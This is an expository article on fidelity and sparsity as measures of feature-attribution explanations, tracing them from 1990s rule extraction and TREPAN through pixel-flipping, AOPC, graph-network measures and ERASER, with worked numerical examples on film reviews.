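# Fidelity and sparsity as measures of feature attribution, from rule extraction to language models

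## Feature attribution and the two measures

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input, such as a word in a paragraph or a region of a photograph, for how much it contributed to that output. People mostly look at the few highest-scoring parts and treat them as the explanation. Two of the measures researchers use to judge such explanations are fidelity and sparsity. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and sparsity is the fraction of the input that the explanation leaves out. Researchers usually measure fidelity by removing the highest-scoring parts, or keeping only those parts, and running the model again.

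### A model, a review and seven scores

A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs with many adjustable values, called weights, that have been fitted to examples. For example, a model that sorts film reviews takes the text of a review as input and outputs two probabilities, one for "positive" and one for "negative". In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained networks for nearly the same task, and their data include the phrase "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", which is labelled negative.

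Suppose the model gives "negative" a high probability. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the arithmetic that produced this number, but the arithmetic is a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and no part of it obviously corresponds to a reason.

A feature is a unit of the input that one can score and remove. In the review, the natural features are the seven words. In a photograph they might be patches of similar pixels, and in a molecule, the atoms. Features need not be the quantities the model computes with. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes the two. A text classifier may turn each word into a row of numbers that means nothing to a reader, but an explanation can still be given in terms of the presence or absence of words.

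An attribution is a list of scores, one per feature (here, seven), for one output of one model. For the probability of "negative", one would expect "routine" to get a high score and "pleasing" a score below zero, because "pleasing" should make that output less likely. It did so in one of the networks that Li and colleagues trained, which made a better prediction for this sentence without the word. The probability of "positive" has its own list of scores, and a second model with different weights may have a very different one. The list doesn't describe the model's behaviour in general, since a word can matter a great deal across thousands of reviews and hardly at all in this one. The selected features are the top-scored ones that a method presents as its explanation, in this case perhaps "mostly" and "routine".

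### How the methods arrive at their scores

The simplest methods use gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes in response to a small change in an input value. A steep gradient, often multiplied by the input value, gives a high score. These scores can be misleading when the output levels off. Once the probability of "negative" is close to its maximum, a small change to "routine" may not affect it, so the word can score near zero even if it determined the prediction.

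*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image or a text whose word representations are all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way. The resulting scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

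Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a network's output score among the input pixels (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*). Starting from the output, each unit passes its share back to the units that fed it, typically in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Positive shares are evidence for the classification and negative ones are evidence against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the same procedure to words.

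Occlusion requires no access to the model's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. A drop in the probability of the right answer meant that the square was covering something important. For text, Li and colleagues erased a word and recorded the change in output.

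A local surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates the large one near a single input. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the input with random features missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected output, and averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression yields SHAP's scores if the copies are weighted in a particular way.

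In many language models, attention weights set how much the model draws on each word's internal representation at a given step. They therefore resemble attributions, but DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) caution in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language systems, that they are not faithful explanations in general. This is probably because earlier layers have already mixed the words together, so a weight on the position of "routine", for example, is partly a weight on its neighbours.

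### Disagreement without an answer key

These methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work. Nearly all run several methods on one prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They counted results as conflicting when the top features differed, were ranked in a different order or had opposite signs. One described a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientists did not mind differences in the raw numbers, since the methods use different scales.

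Some of this conflict follows from the definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are zero at the baseline. In the input the first is one and the second is three, so the output rises from zero to one. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from baseline to input. SHAP averages over the orders in which the numbers can be changed, and it gives each number half the credit because neither can raise the output until the other has gone up too. Neither answer is wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one or the other "somewhat subjective".

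The choice of baseline has a similar effect. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the baseline changes. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), concludes that no method is free of such assumptions. Each method defines, for instance, what it means for a feature to be absent. Two conflicting attributions may therefore be correct answers to slightly different questions.

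Attributions for an ordinary trained model can't be checked against the true scores, because no list of those scores exists. The human labels on the film reviews record which verdict is right, not how the model reached its own. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that take graphs such as molecules as input, points out that the difficulty remains even when researchers plant a known pattern in artificial data. Even if the pattern determines the correct label, the model may have learned to predict that label from something else.

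An odd-looking attribution has at least two possible explanations. If a method ranks "an" as the most important word in the review, the method may be wrong, or the model may really depend on "an". Sundararajan and colleagues found these cases so hard to separate by experiment that they justified their method by axioms, general properties that any attribution should have.

### The removal test, and why size has to come with it

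Most researchers have taken a more practical approach. An attribution implies something about how the model will behave on altered inputs, which is easy to check. If "mostly" and "routine" drove the prediction, the model should give "negative" a much lower probability when they are removed, leaving "an intermittently pleasing but effort". The words "mostly routine" alone should get nearly the same probability of "negative" as the full review. DeYoung and colleagues measure the first property as comprehensiveness and the second as sufficiency.

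An explanation can do well on one half and badly on the other. Suppose the review also called the film dull. "Routine" alone might then be enough for a negative verdict, so it would do well on the test that keeps it and drops the rest. It would do badly on the test that deletes it, because "dull" would still be there and the verdict would change little. An explanation that does well on both halves comes close to the ideal described in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which is to contain "all and only the elements responsible for the prediction".

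The test relies on assumptions of its own. Deleting a word can leave text that nobody would write, such as "an intermittently pleasing but effort", and a model may respond erratically to it simply because its training data held nothing similar. The fall in probability is then partly an effect of the damage. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that such scores also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. "Intermittently" hardly fits that assumption, since it affects the verdict only through "pleasing".

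A simpler problem would remain even if removal worked perfectly. Suppose a method highlights all seven words. Deleting them leaves an empty text and no basis for a verdict, and keeping them leaves the review unchanged. The explanation passes both halves of the test, but the reader learns nothing from it. Rathee and colleagues point out that, for graphs, the full input is always a faithful explanation, so one has to report an explanation's size along with its fidelity.

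Size also matters in less extreme cases. If one method selects two words and another selects five, deleting the five will usually do more harm whichever words they are, because that removes most of the review. A comparison is fair only when both methods select the same number of features, and it helps to know how much damage deleting the same number of random words would do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single words with explanations made of longer spans. To account for the difference in size, it evens out the number of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) before applying the test.

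Sparsity alone is just as easy to satisfy. An explanation that consists only of the word "an" is as short as possible, but it is almost certainly worthless.

People want short explanations because long ones are hard to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to follow it, even if every weight is shown. The right length depends on the reader. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant, who needs a short list in which every item would change the decision, with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The scientist may prefer a long list with some false leads to a short one that omits a discovery.

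### Fidelity and plausibility

"Fidelity" and "faithfulness" mean the same thing, and writers on language models mostly use "faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and for one message LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for assigning a text to either topic, but almost all the training messages that contained "Posting" belonged to the atheism group, and the classifier had picked up on that. The explanation's implausibility was valuable because it exposed a classifier that looked accurate but would have failed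 on messages from anywhere else. Conversely, a system that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones will sound sensible, but nothing ties its explanations to the computation behind the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that seem sound, and believes the model based its forecast on those reasons.

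From this they conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, a rule that many researchers had not followed. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, though none of the highlights shows what the model actually did. I find no gap in the argument about faithfulness, but usefulness remains a separate and legitimate aim, as they acknowledge.

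DeYoung and colleagues score plausibility and faithfulness separately. They measure plausibility by overlap with the passages that human annotators marked, and faithfulness by the effect of removing words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever produces the explanation, rather than a property of the explanation.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read omits some of what the model computed, so it will mislead for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They ask instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or even for a single input.

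## Where fidelity and sparsity came from

Researchers measured how closely explanations match models long before explanations took the form of scores for pixels or words. In the 1990s, an explanation was usually a set of rules or a decision tree that imitated an entire neural network. Fidelity was the rate at which the explanation and the network gave the same answer, and the number of rules or the size of the tree served the purpose that sparsity serves now. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers began applying both measures to explanations of single predictions and changed the definitions considerably.

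### Rules that imitate a whole network

Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then rules that people can read. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates it with a network whose five on-or-off inputs have weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The network adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs "yes" if the total is above 9. Three rules are enough to predict its output for all 32 combinations of inputs. The output is "yes" if the first three inputs are on, if the first two are on and the fifth is off, or if the first and third are on and the fifth is off.

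Exact descriptions become impractical as the number of inputs grows. A rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so each extra input triples the number of possible rules. With twenty inputs, there are about 3.5 billion. Search methods therefore used shortcuts, and some of the rules they found were wrong.

Craven describes how Saito and Nakano checked a candidate rule in 1988. They switched on only the inputs that the rule required to be on and ran the network. Then they also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be off and ran it again. They accepted the rule if the network gave the expected class on the first run and a different one on the second. The first run resembles the later test that keeps the selected features and drops everything else. The check could pass a bad rule because the search allowed only a few "off" conditions per rule. If a "yes"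 depended on three inputs being off, a rule that mentioned only two of them might still pass.

By 1995 there were enough methods for extracting rules from neural networks that *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed a common framework for judging them. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) summarises the framework's four criteria. Fidelity is usually the percentage of test examples that the rules and the network classify in the same way. Accuracy is the percentage that the rules classify correctly. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test examples in the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Fidelity in this sense was measured on ordinary test examples, so nothing had to be removed from an input.

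### TREPAN and the size of a tree

Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm designed primarily for fidelity to a trained network. It produces a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the input that ends in a classification. TREPAN builds the tree to match the network's outputs rather than the true labels. It also generates new examples and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 examples before it chooses each question.

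TREPAN adds each question where it could increase the tree's fidelity most. For each possible place, it multiplies the share of examples that reach that place by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. Suppose 40% of examples reach one place and the tree disagrees with the network on 10% of them, while 5% reach another and the tree disagrees on half of them. The products are 0.04 and 0.025, so TREPAN adds the next question at the first place. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 questions because a tree that matches a network closely may be too large to read.

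They tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients); predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (435 members); recognising promoters, the DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins (468 examples); and recognising DNA regions that code for proteins (20,000 examples). For comparison, they grew trees directly from the data with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

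| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Questions, TREPAN | Questions, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees had fewer questions than C4.5's on every task, but each question could be more complicated. A question in a C4.5 tree tests one feature, whereas one in a TREPAN tree can be "are at least two of these three conditions true?". When Craven and Shavlik counted the individual conditions, TREPAN's trees were slightly larger than C4.5's for heart disease and voting, and about twice as large for promoters (23.8 conditions against 11.2). Only the protein-coding tree was still much smaller (36 against 155). They concluded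 that the two kinds of tree were about equally comprehensible. They had found comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used size instead, without testing whether anyone understood the trees. Craven defends this by citing psychological research in which people preferred simple concepts.

The thesis also contains an early example of the trade-off between the two measures. Craven let the trees grow to 31 questions and plotted fidelity against size. On one task, predicting the stress pattern of common English words from their spelling, fidelity kept rising as the tree grew, so the user had to choose a compromise between fidelity and size. For a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, a tree with one question had a fidelity of nearly 80%, and further questions hardly improved it.

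That figure made the exchange-rate tree look worse than it was. Trading on the tree's predictions produced almost the same profits and losses over time as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation is that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, and the tree often got the direction of these small changes wrong but followed the large ones well. Similarly, a tree with four questions chose the same action as a network controlling lifts in a simulated building in 89.4% of situations, and most of the disagreements arose where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. A percentage of matching answers counts a disagreement over a near-tie the same as a serious error. Later measures avoid this by recording how far the model's probability moves.

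### Copying the network's mistakes

The framework of 1995 asked for rules with both high fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou showed that this is sometimes impossible. Write R(x) for the rules' answer to an input x, N(x) for the network's answer and h(x) for the correct one. Then

fidelity = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

where Pr is the proportion of test examples for which the statement in brackets is true. Now take an example that the network gets wrong. If the rules repeat the mistake, their fidelity goes up and their accuracy goes down. If they give the correct answer, the reverse happens. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the accuracy of the network, mistakes included.

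In the voting results, TREPAN's tree differed from the network on 4.1% of the 435 members of Congress, or about 18 people. There were only two parties, so whenever they differed, one of them was right. The network classified about six more members correctly than the tree did, so it was right on about 12 of the 18 and the tree on about six. Those six improved the tree's accuracy but lowered its fidelity.

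Zhou concluded that researchers had mixed up two aims. Some wanted an accurate, readable classifier and used the network only to get one, so they had no reason to care about fidelity. Accuracy was irrelevant to others, who wanted to understand the network itself. Zhou adds that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable for this second aim, because they can't show how the network works. The same applies to feature attribution. Since the classifier relied on "Posting", an explanation of it should include that word.

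### From the whole model to one prediction

A tree with 15 questions may imitate a network with a few dozen meaningful inputs fairly well, but it is unlikely to imitate one that classifies photographs, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. But Craven had already noted that in some fields it is enough to explain how a system classified an individual case, without describing the whole model.

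LIME, the local surrogate method of Ribeiro and colleagues, made this a problem of balancing fidelity against length. To explain the output of a model f for an input x, it looks for the readable model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term, L, measures infidelity near x. It sums the squared differences between the two models' outputs on LIME's altered copies of the input, weighting each copy by its closeness to x, πₓ. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity. It can be the number of features with non-zero coefficients in a linear formula, or the depth of a decision tree.

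Adding the two terms requires deciding how much fidelity must improve to justify one extra word. LIME avoids this decision by having the user set a maximum number of features, K. The penalty is zero for formulas within that limit and infinite for the rest. LIME then looks for the most faithful formula within the limit.

Local fidelity is a much weaker requirement than TREPAN's, because the formula only has to match the model on variations of a single input. The comparison also uses inputs with features missing instead of ordinary test examples.

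TREPAN's tree and LIME's formula both make predictions, so researchers can compare them with the model's. A list of scores from gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation makes no predictions, so researchers had to test it another way.

### Flipping pixels

Bach and colleagues, who introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015, tested its scores by flipping individual pixels in images whose pixels are either on or off and watching the classifier's output. If the scores are right, flipping the highest-scoring pixels should make the output fall quickly.

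Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They worked with heatmaps, which are attributions displayed as images. Their procedure, "most relevant first", has four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into small square regions and rank them by their scores in the heatmap.
2. Replace every pixel in the top-ranked region with a random value.
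3. Run the classifier on the damaged photograph and record its score for the class that it originally predicted.
4. Move on to the next region in the ranking, leaving the earlier damage in place, and repeat.

The recorded scores form a perturbation curve, which starts at the score for the intact photograph and falls faster the better the ranking is. Samek and colleagues summarise it as the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. If f(k) is the classifier's score after the replacement of k regions and L is the total number replaced, then

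AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum of [f(0) − f(k)] for k = 0, 1, …, L

averaged over all the images. This is the average distance by which the score has fallen below its starting point.

Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as three regions are removed. The falls from the starting score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is 1.7/4, or 0.425. If another heatmap ranks the same three regions in a different order, the scores might go from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, for an AOPC of 0.275. Both orders end at the same score because they remove the same regions, but the first ranking places the important region earlier. The measure therefore favours explanations in which a few features account for most of the score, and it doesn't require a cutoff for which features belong to the explanation.

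Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections, ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They replaced the first 100 regions in each ranking, each 9 by 9 pixels, with random values. This changed 15.7% of the image, and they repeated it ten times to even out the effect of the random values. They chose random values to find regions that matter regardless of what replaces them. Later experiments addressed the objection that the resulting squares of coloured noise are unlike anything in a normal photograph.

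They compared three kinds of heatmap with a random ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's method of running a network's layers in reverse to project its output back onto the image, came second. Sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient at each pixel, came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than the random ranking.

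Samek and colleagues offer two reasons why gradients did poorly. First, a gradient shows which tiny changes would make a picture more or less like a car, not what makes it look like a car now. Second, the classifier was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 pictures were somewhat unfamiliar to it, and its gradients on them may have been erratic. Without the random ranking for comparison, one might have mistaken the sensitivity heatmaps, which explained nothing, for a weak explanation.

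Bach and Binder worked on both this comparison and the winning method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The team defends the test by saying that it assumes only that a good heatmap ranks the relevant regions first, and doesn't use the principle behind their method. This is reasonable, but the comparison still needs to be repeated by others because inventors of one of the three methods ranked them.

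AOPC also depends on the classifier, so values from different models are not directly comparable. Samek and colleagues calculated it at successive stages of a network's training on small images and found that it rose and fell with the network's performance. They hoped to use this relationship to judge networks without labelled data.

They thought a heatmap should highlight only the relevant parts of an image, so they measured the size of each one as a compressed image file. Scattered specks make the file larger. In PNG format, the files averaged 154 or 155 kilobytes for layer-wise relevance propagation, 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for sensitivity analysis. The three methods ranked in the same order in JPEG format and by AOPC. File size is a better measure of noise than of sparsity, because a smooth blur over the whole photograph would also compress well, although it leaves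 nothing out.

### Both measures together, on molecules

In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Pope, Kolouri and colleagues evaluated attributions with measures they called fidelity and sparsity. They studied networks that take graphs as input. In three of their five tasks, each graph was a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. One of the molecular data sets, BBBP, records whether each of about 2,000 molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. The other two tasks used photographs, represented as graphs of the objects in them.

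For each input they produced one heatmap for each of the two possible classes, and scaled the scores so that all of them together added up to one. They then defined three measures:

- Fidelity is the fall in classification accuracy after occluding every node with a score above 0.01, averaged over the two classes.
- Contrastivity is the number of nodes flagged for one class but not the other, divided by the number flagged for at least one class.
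- Sparsity is one minus the share of all nodes that are flagged for at least one class.

They adapted several methods from image classifiers. Contrastive gradient is the plain gradient without its negative values. Grad-CAM scores an atom by how strongly it activates the patterns in the network's last layer that favour a class, and a variant averages this over all the layers. Excitation backpropagation hands the output back through the network along positive weights only, and its contrastive version concentrates on what is specific to one class. Pope and colleagues report these averages for BBBP:

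| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive gradient | 0.19 | 0.45% | 0.22% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 99.99% | 6.26% |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over layers | 0.17 | 41.06% | 0.01% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.18 | 50.87% | 40.35% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.18 | 96.97% | 40.54% |

Fidelity ranges only from 0.17 to 0.19 across the methods, while sparsity ranges from almost zero to 40.5%. Pope and colleagues name contrastive gradient as the method with the highest fidelity, but it flags 99.8% of the atoms. Occluding nearly the whole molecule is bound to damage the prediction, yet contrastive gradient's fidelity is only 0.01 higher than that of excitation backpropagation, which leaves out two fifths of the atoms. On BACE, another molecular data set, both methods have a fidelity of 0.38, even though excitation backpropagation leaves out 51%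 of the atoms. Contrastive gradient has a clear lead on the remaining three tasks, but it flags at least 85% of the nodes there too. The table has no row for randomly chosen atoms, so readers can't tell how much of any fall in accuracy comes from picking the right atoms and how much from removing a lot of them.

The threshold probably contributed to this. A molecule with 25 atoms has 50 scores, 25 for each class, and if they add up to one, the average score is 0.02, twice the threshold. A method that spread its scores evenly would therefore flag every atom in any molecule with fewer than 50 atoms.

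The definition of sparsity also lowers the scores of methods that separate the classes well, because it counts the atoms flagged for either class. Grad-CAM's two heatmaps for a molecule have almost no atoms in common. Together they cover about 94% of the atoms, so each covers about 47% on average. The two heatmaps from excitation backpropagation overlap heavily. Together they cover about 60% of the atoms, but the figures for overlap imply that each covers roughly 45%. The two methods' explanations of a single class are therefore about the same length, but Grad-CAM's sparsity score is 6% and excitation backpropagation's is 40%.

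Using accuracy brings back the problem that Zhou had pointed out. Accuracy depends on the true labels, so if occluding some atoms turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the fidelity score goes down, even though those atoms influenced the model. A drop in confidence from 99% to 51% doesn't affect the score. Later measures, such as Fidelity+ and Fidelity- for graphs and the ERASER benchmark's pair for text, have versions that track the probability of the model's original prediction, with separate scores for removing the features and for keeping only those features.

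Pope and colleagues considered more than fidelity when recommending a method. They rejected contrastive gradient for explaining particular classes because its heatmaps for the two classes were nearly identical. They preferred Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size, and contrastive excitation backpropagation for large graphs, where people can't inspect every node. They described the fidelity of contrastive excitation backpropagation as low. It was low on the photograph tasks, at 0.07 and 0.04, but on BBBP it was about the same as the other methods'.

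A longer paper on the molecules, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), gives an example of an explanation that was too sparse. Chemists treat the benzene ring as a unit, but contrastive excitation backpropagation highlighted only part of it, while Grad-CAM did better. Pope and colleagues inferred that there is a best level of sparsity, which may depend on the application.

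## Formulas for fidelity and sparsity, with a worked example

Most current measures of fidelity are based on the model's output on the full input minus its output on either the input without the selected features or the selected features alone. Researchers who work on graphs call these two differences Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, and those who work on text call them comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

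### Two subtractions

Let x be an input and S the set of selected features. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for x, and follow the probability of that same class when the input changes. Then

Fidelity+ = f(x) − f(x without S)

Fidelity- = f(x) − f(S alone)

Researchers average each score over all test inputs. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as a measure of how necessary the explanation is to the prediction, and Fidelity- as a measure of how sufficient it is. A good explanation has high Fidelity+ and low Fidelity-.

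Both scores can be negative. A negative Fidelity+ means that the model is more confident in its prediction without the selected features, which is unexpected if the prediction depended on them. A negative Fidelity- means that the model is more confident with the selected features alone than with the whole input, and *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) counts this as a good result.

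*GStarX* (2022) gives an example from a data set of molecules that may cause mutations in a bacterium. Chemists attribute the mutations to nitro groups, each made of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. For one molecule, keeping only the nitro groups gave a Fidelity- of −0.143, and keeping only their oxygen atoms gave −0.234. The oxygen atoms therefore seem to be enough for the network's prediction, without the nitrogen. But a few disconnected oxygen atoms are not a molecule, so the unusual input may account for some of the difference.

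The accuracy versions of the two scores record only whether the prediction changes. For Fidelity+, the formula is

Fidelity+ (accuracy) = 1[x gives y] − 1[x without S gives y]

where 1[…] is one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. If y is the class that the model originally predicted, the first term is always one, and the average is the share of inputs whose prediction changes. If y is the true label, the score has the weakness of Pope and colleagues' fidelity, which could fall when a wrong prediction became right. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists the same quantities under other names. Its "probability of necessity" is the share of graphs whose prediction changes when the explanation is taken out, and its "probability of sufficiency" is the share whose prediction stays the same when only the explanation is left.

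DeYoung and colleagues apply the probability versions to text. When a method scores every token without determining how many belong to the explanation, they select the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average length of the passages that human annotators marked in the same data set. This makes the explanations from all the methods equally long, but that length reflects how people read the texts. If the model relies on fewer words than people mark, every explanation will include words the model doesn't rely on.

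### The measures on a six-word review

In this example, a model classifies the review "a gorgeous witty but overlong film" using a fixed weight for each word: +2 for "gorgeous", +1 for "witty", −1 for "overlong" and 0 for the other three. The model adds the weights of the words that are present and turns the sum s into a probability of "positive" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of zero gives 0.5, and the full review's sum of 2 gives 0.881.

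This model works equally well on any subset of the words, so removing a word only takes away its weight. The example shows how the measures behave when removing a word has no other effect. Sparsity here is the share of the six words that the explanation leaves out.

| Selected words | Sparsity | Comprehensiveness (Fidelity+) | Sufficiency (Fidelity-) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 0.83 | 0.381 | 0.000 |
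| witty | 0.83 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| overlong | 0.83 | −0.072 | 0.612 |
| film | 0.83 | 0.000 | 0.381 |
| gorgeous, witty | 0.67 | 0.612 | −0.072 |
| all except "overlong" | 0.17 | 0.612 | −0.072 |
| all six | 0.00 | 0.381 | 0.000 |

Removing "gorgeous" lowers the sum to zero and the probability to 0.5, a fall of 0.381. Keeping only "gorgeous" gives a sum of 2, the same as the full review, so its sufficiency is zero. "Witty" and "overlong" also affect the output, but they cancel each other out, so a sufficiency of zero doesn't show that "gorgeous" is the only word that affects the output.

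Removing both "gorgeous" and "witty" leaves a sum of −1 and a probability of 0.269, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.612. With only those two words, the sum is 3 and the probability is 0.953, higher than for the full review, so sufficiency is −0.072. It is negative because the explanation omits "overlong", the only word that lowered the probability. Omitting it is fine when explaining why the model predicted "positive", but not when explaining why the probability wasn't higher.

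No choice of words could have a comprehensiveness above 0.612, because removing words can't bring the review's sum below −1. If the review didn't contain "overlong", the lowest possible sum would be zero. This maximum comprehensiveness depends on the model and the input, so 0.4 may be excellent for one review and mediocre for another.

The scores for individual words also don't sum to the score for removing them together. Removing "witty" from the full review lowers the probability by 0.150, but removing it once "gorgeous" is already gone lowers the probability by a further 0.231. The weight of "witty" is the same in both cases, but the logistic function is flatter near 1, so the same change in the sum has less effect there. The accuracy version of Fidelity+ would be 0 for "witty", because removing that word alone leaves the prediction at "positive".

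Removing all six words gives 0.381 again. Every ranking eventually removes all the words and ends with this score, so the score contains no information about the ranking. It is lower than the score for two words because removing all six also removes "overlong". The five-word explanation has the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the two-word one. They differ only in sparsity, because three of the five words are filler.

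As a baseline, average comprehensiveness is 0.076 for one randomly chosen word and 0.143 for a random pair. Together, "gorgeous" and "witty" score 0.469 higher than the average random pair.

### Averages and curves

A result at a single cutoff may not hold at another. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over five cutoffs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. If S₁ to S₅ are the tokens selected at these cutoffs and S₀ is the empty set,

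average comprehensiveness = 1/6 × the sum of [f(x) − f(x without Sₖ)] for k = 0, 1, …, 5

They define average sufficiency in the same way. The method is the AOPC that Samek and colleagues used on photographs, with percentages instead of a fixed number of regions. The percentages are meant to make texts of different lengths comparable. For film reviews, which average 774 tokens in the benchmark, the cutoffs are about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. The percentages work less well for e-SNLI, whose sentence pairs average 16 tokens, because 1% of 16 is less than one token.

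The benchmark's results also include a random ranking of tokens, which serves as a baseline for the other scores. On film reviews, LIME clearly beat the random ranking, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. On e-SNLI, ranking tokens by attention gave a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the random ranking's 0.487. On Evidence Inference, a set of long articles about clinical trials, attention's sufficiency of −0.023 was no better than the random ranking's −0.026, though it would look excellent without that comparison. Any selection of tokens may look sufficient if the model's output hardly depends on its input.

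In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) track the model's output until the whole image has been removed. Their deletion test works like Samek and colleagues' test on photographs, but it removes pixels instead of square regions and replaces them with a constant value instead of random ones. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in order of their scores, so a high area is good.

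In the film review, deleting "gorgeous", "witty", the three neutral words and then "overlong", one at a time, gives probabilities of 0.881, 0.5, 0.269 (four times) and 0.5, starting with the full text. The area under this curve, with straight lines between the points, is 0.378. Adding the words to an empty text in the same order gives 0.5, 0.881, 0.953 (four times) and 0.881, with an area of 0.897. Deleting the words in the reverse order would also give 0.897, because it produces the same seven texts.

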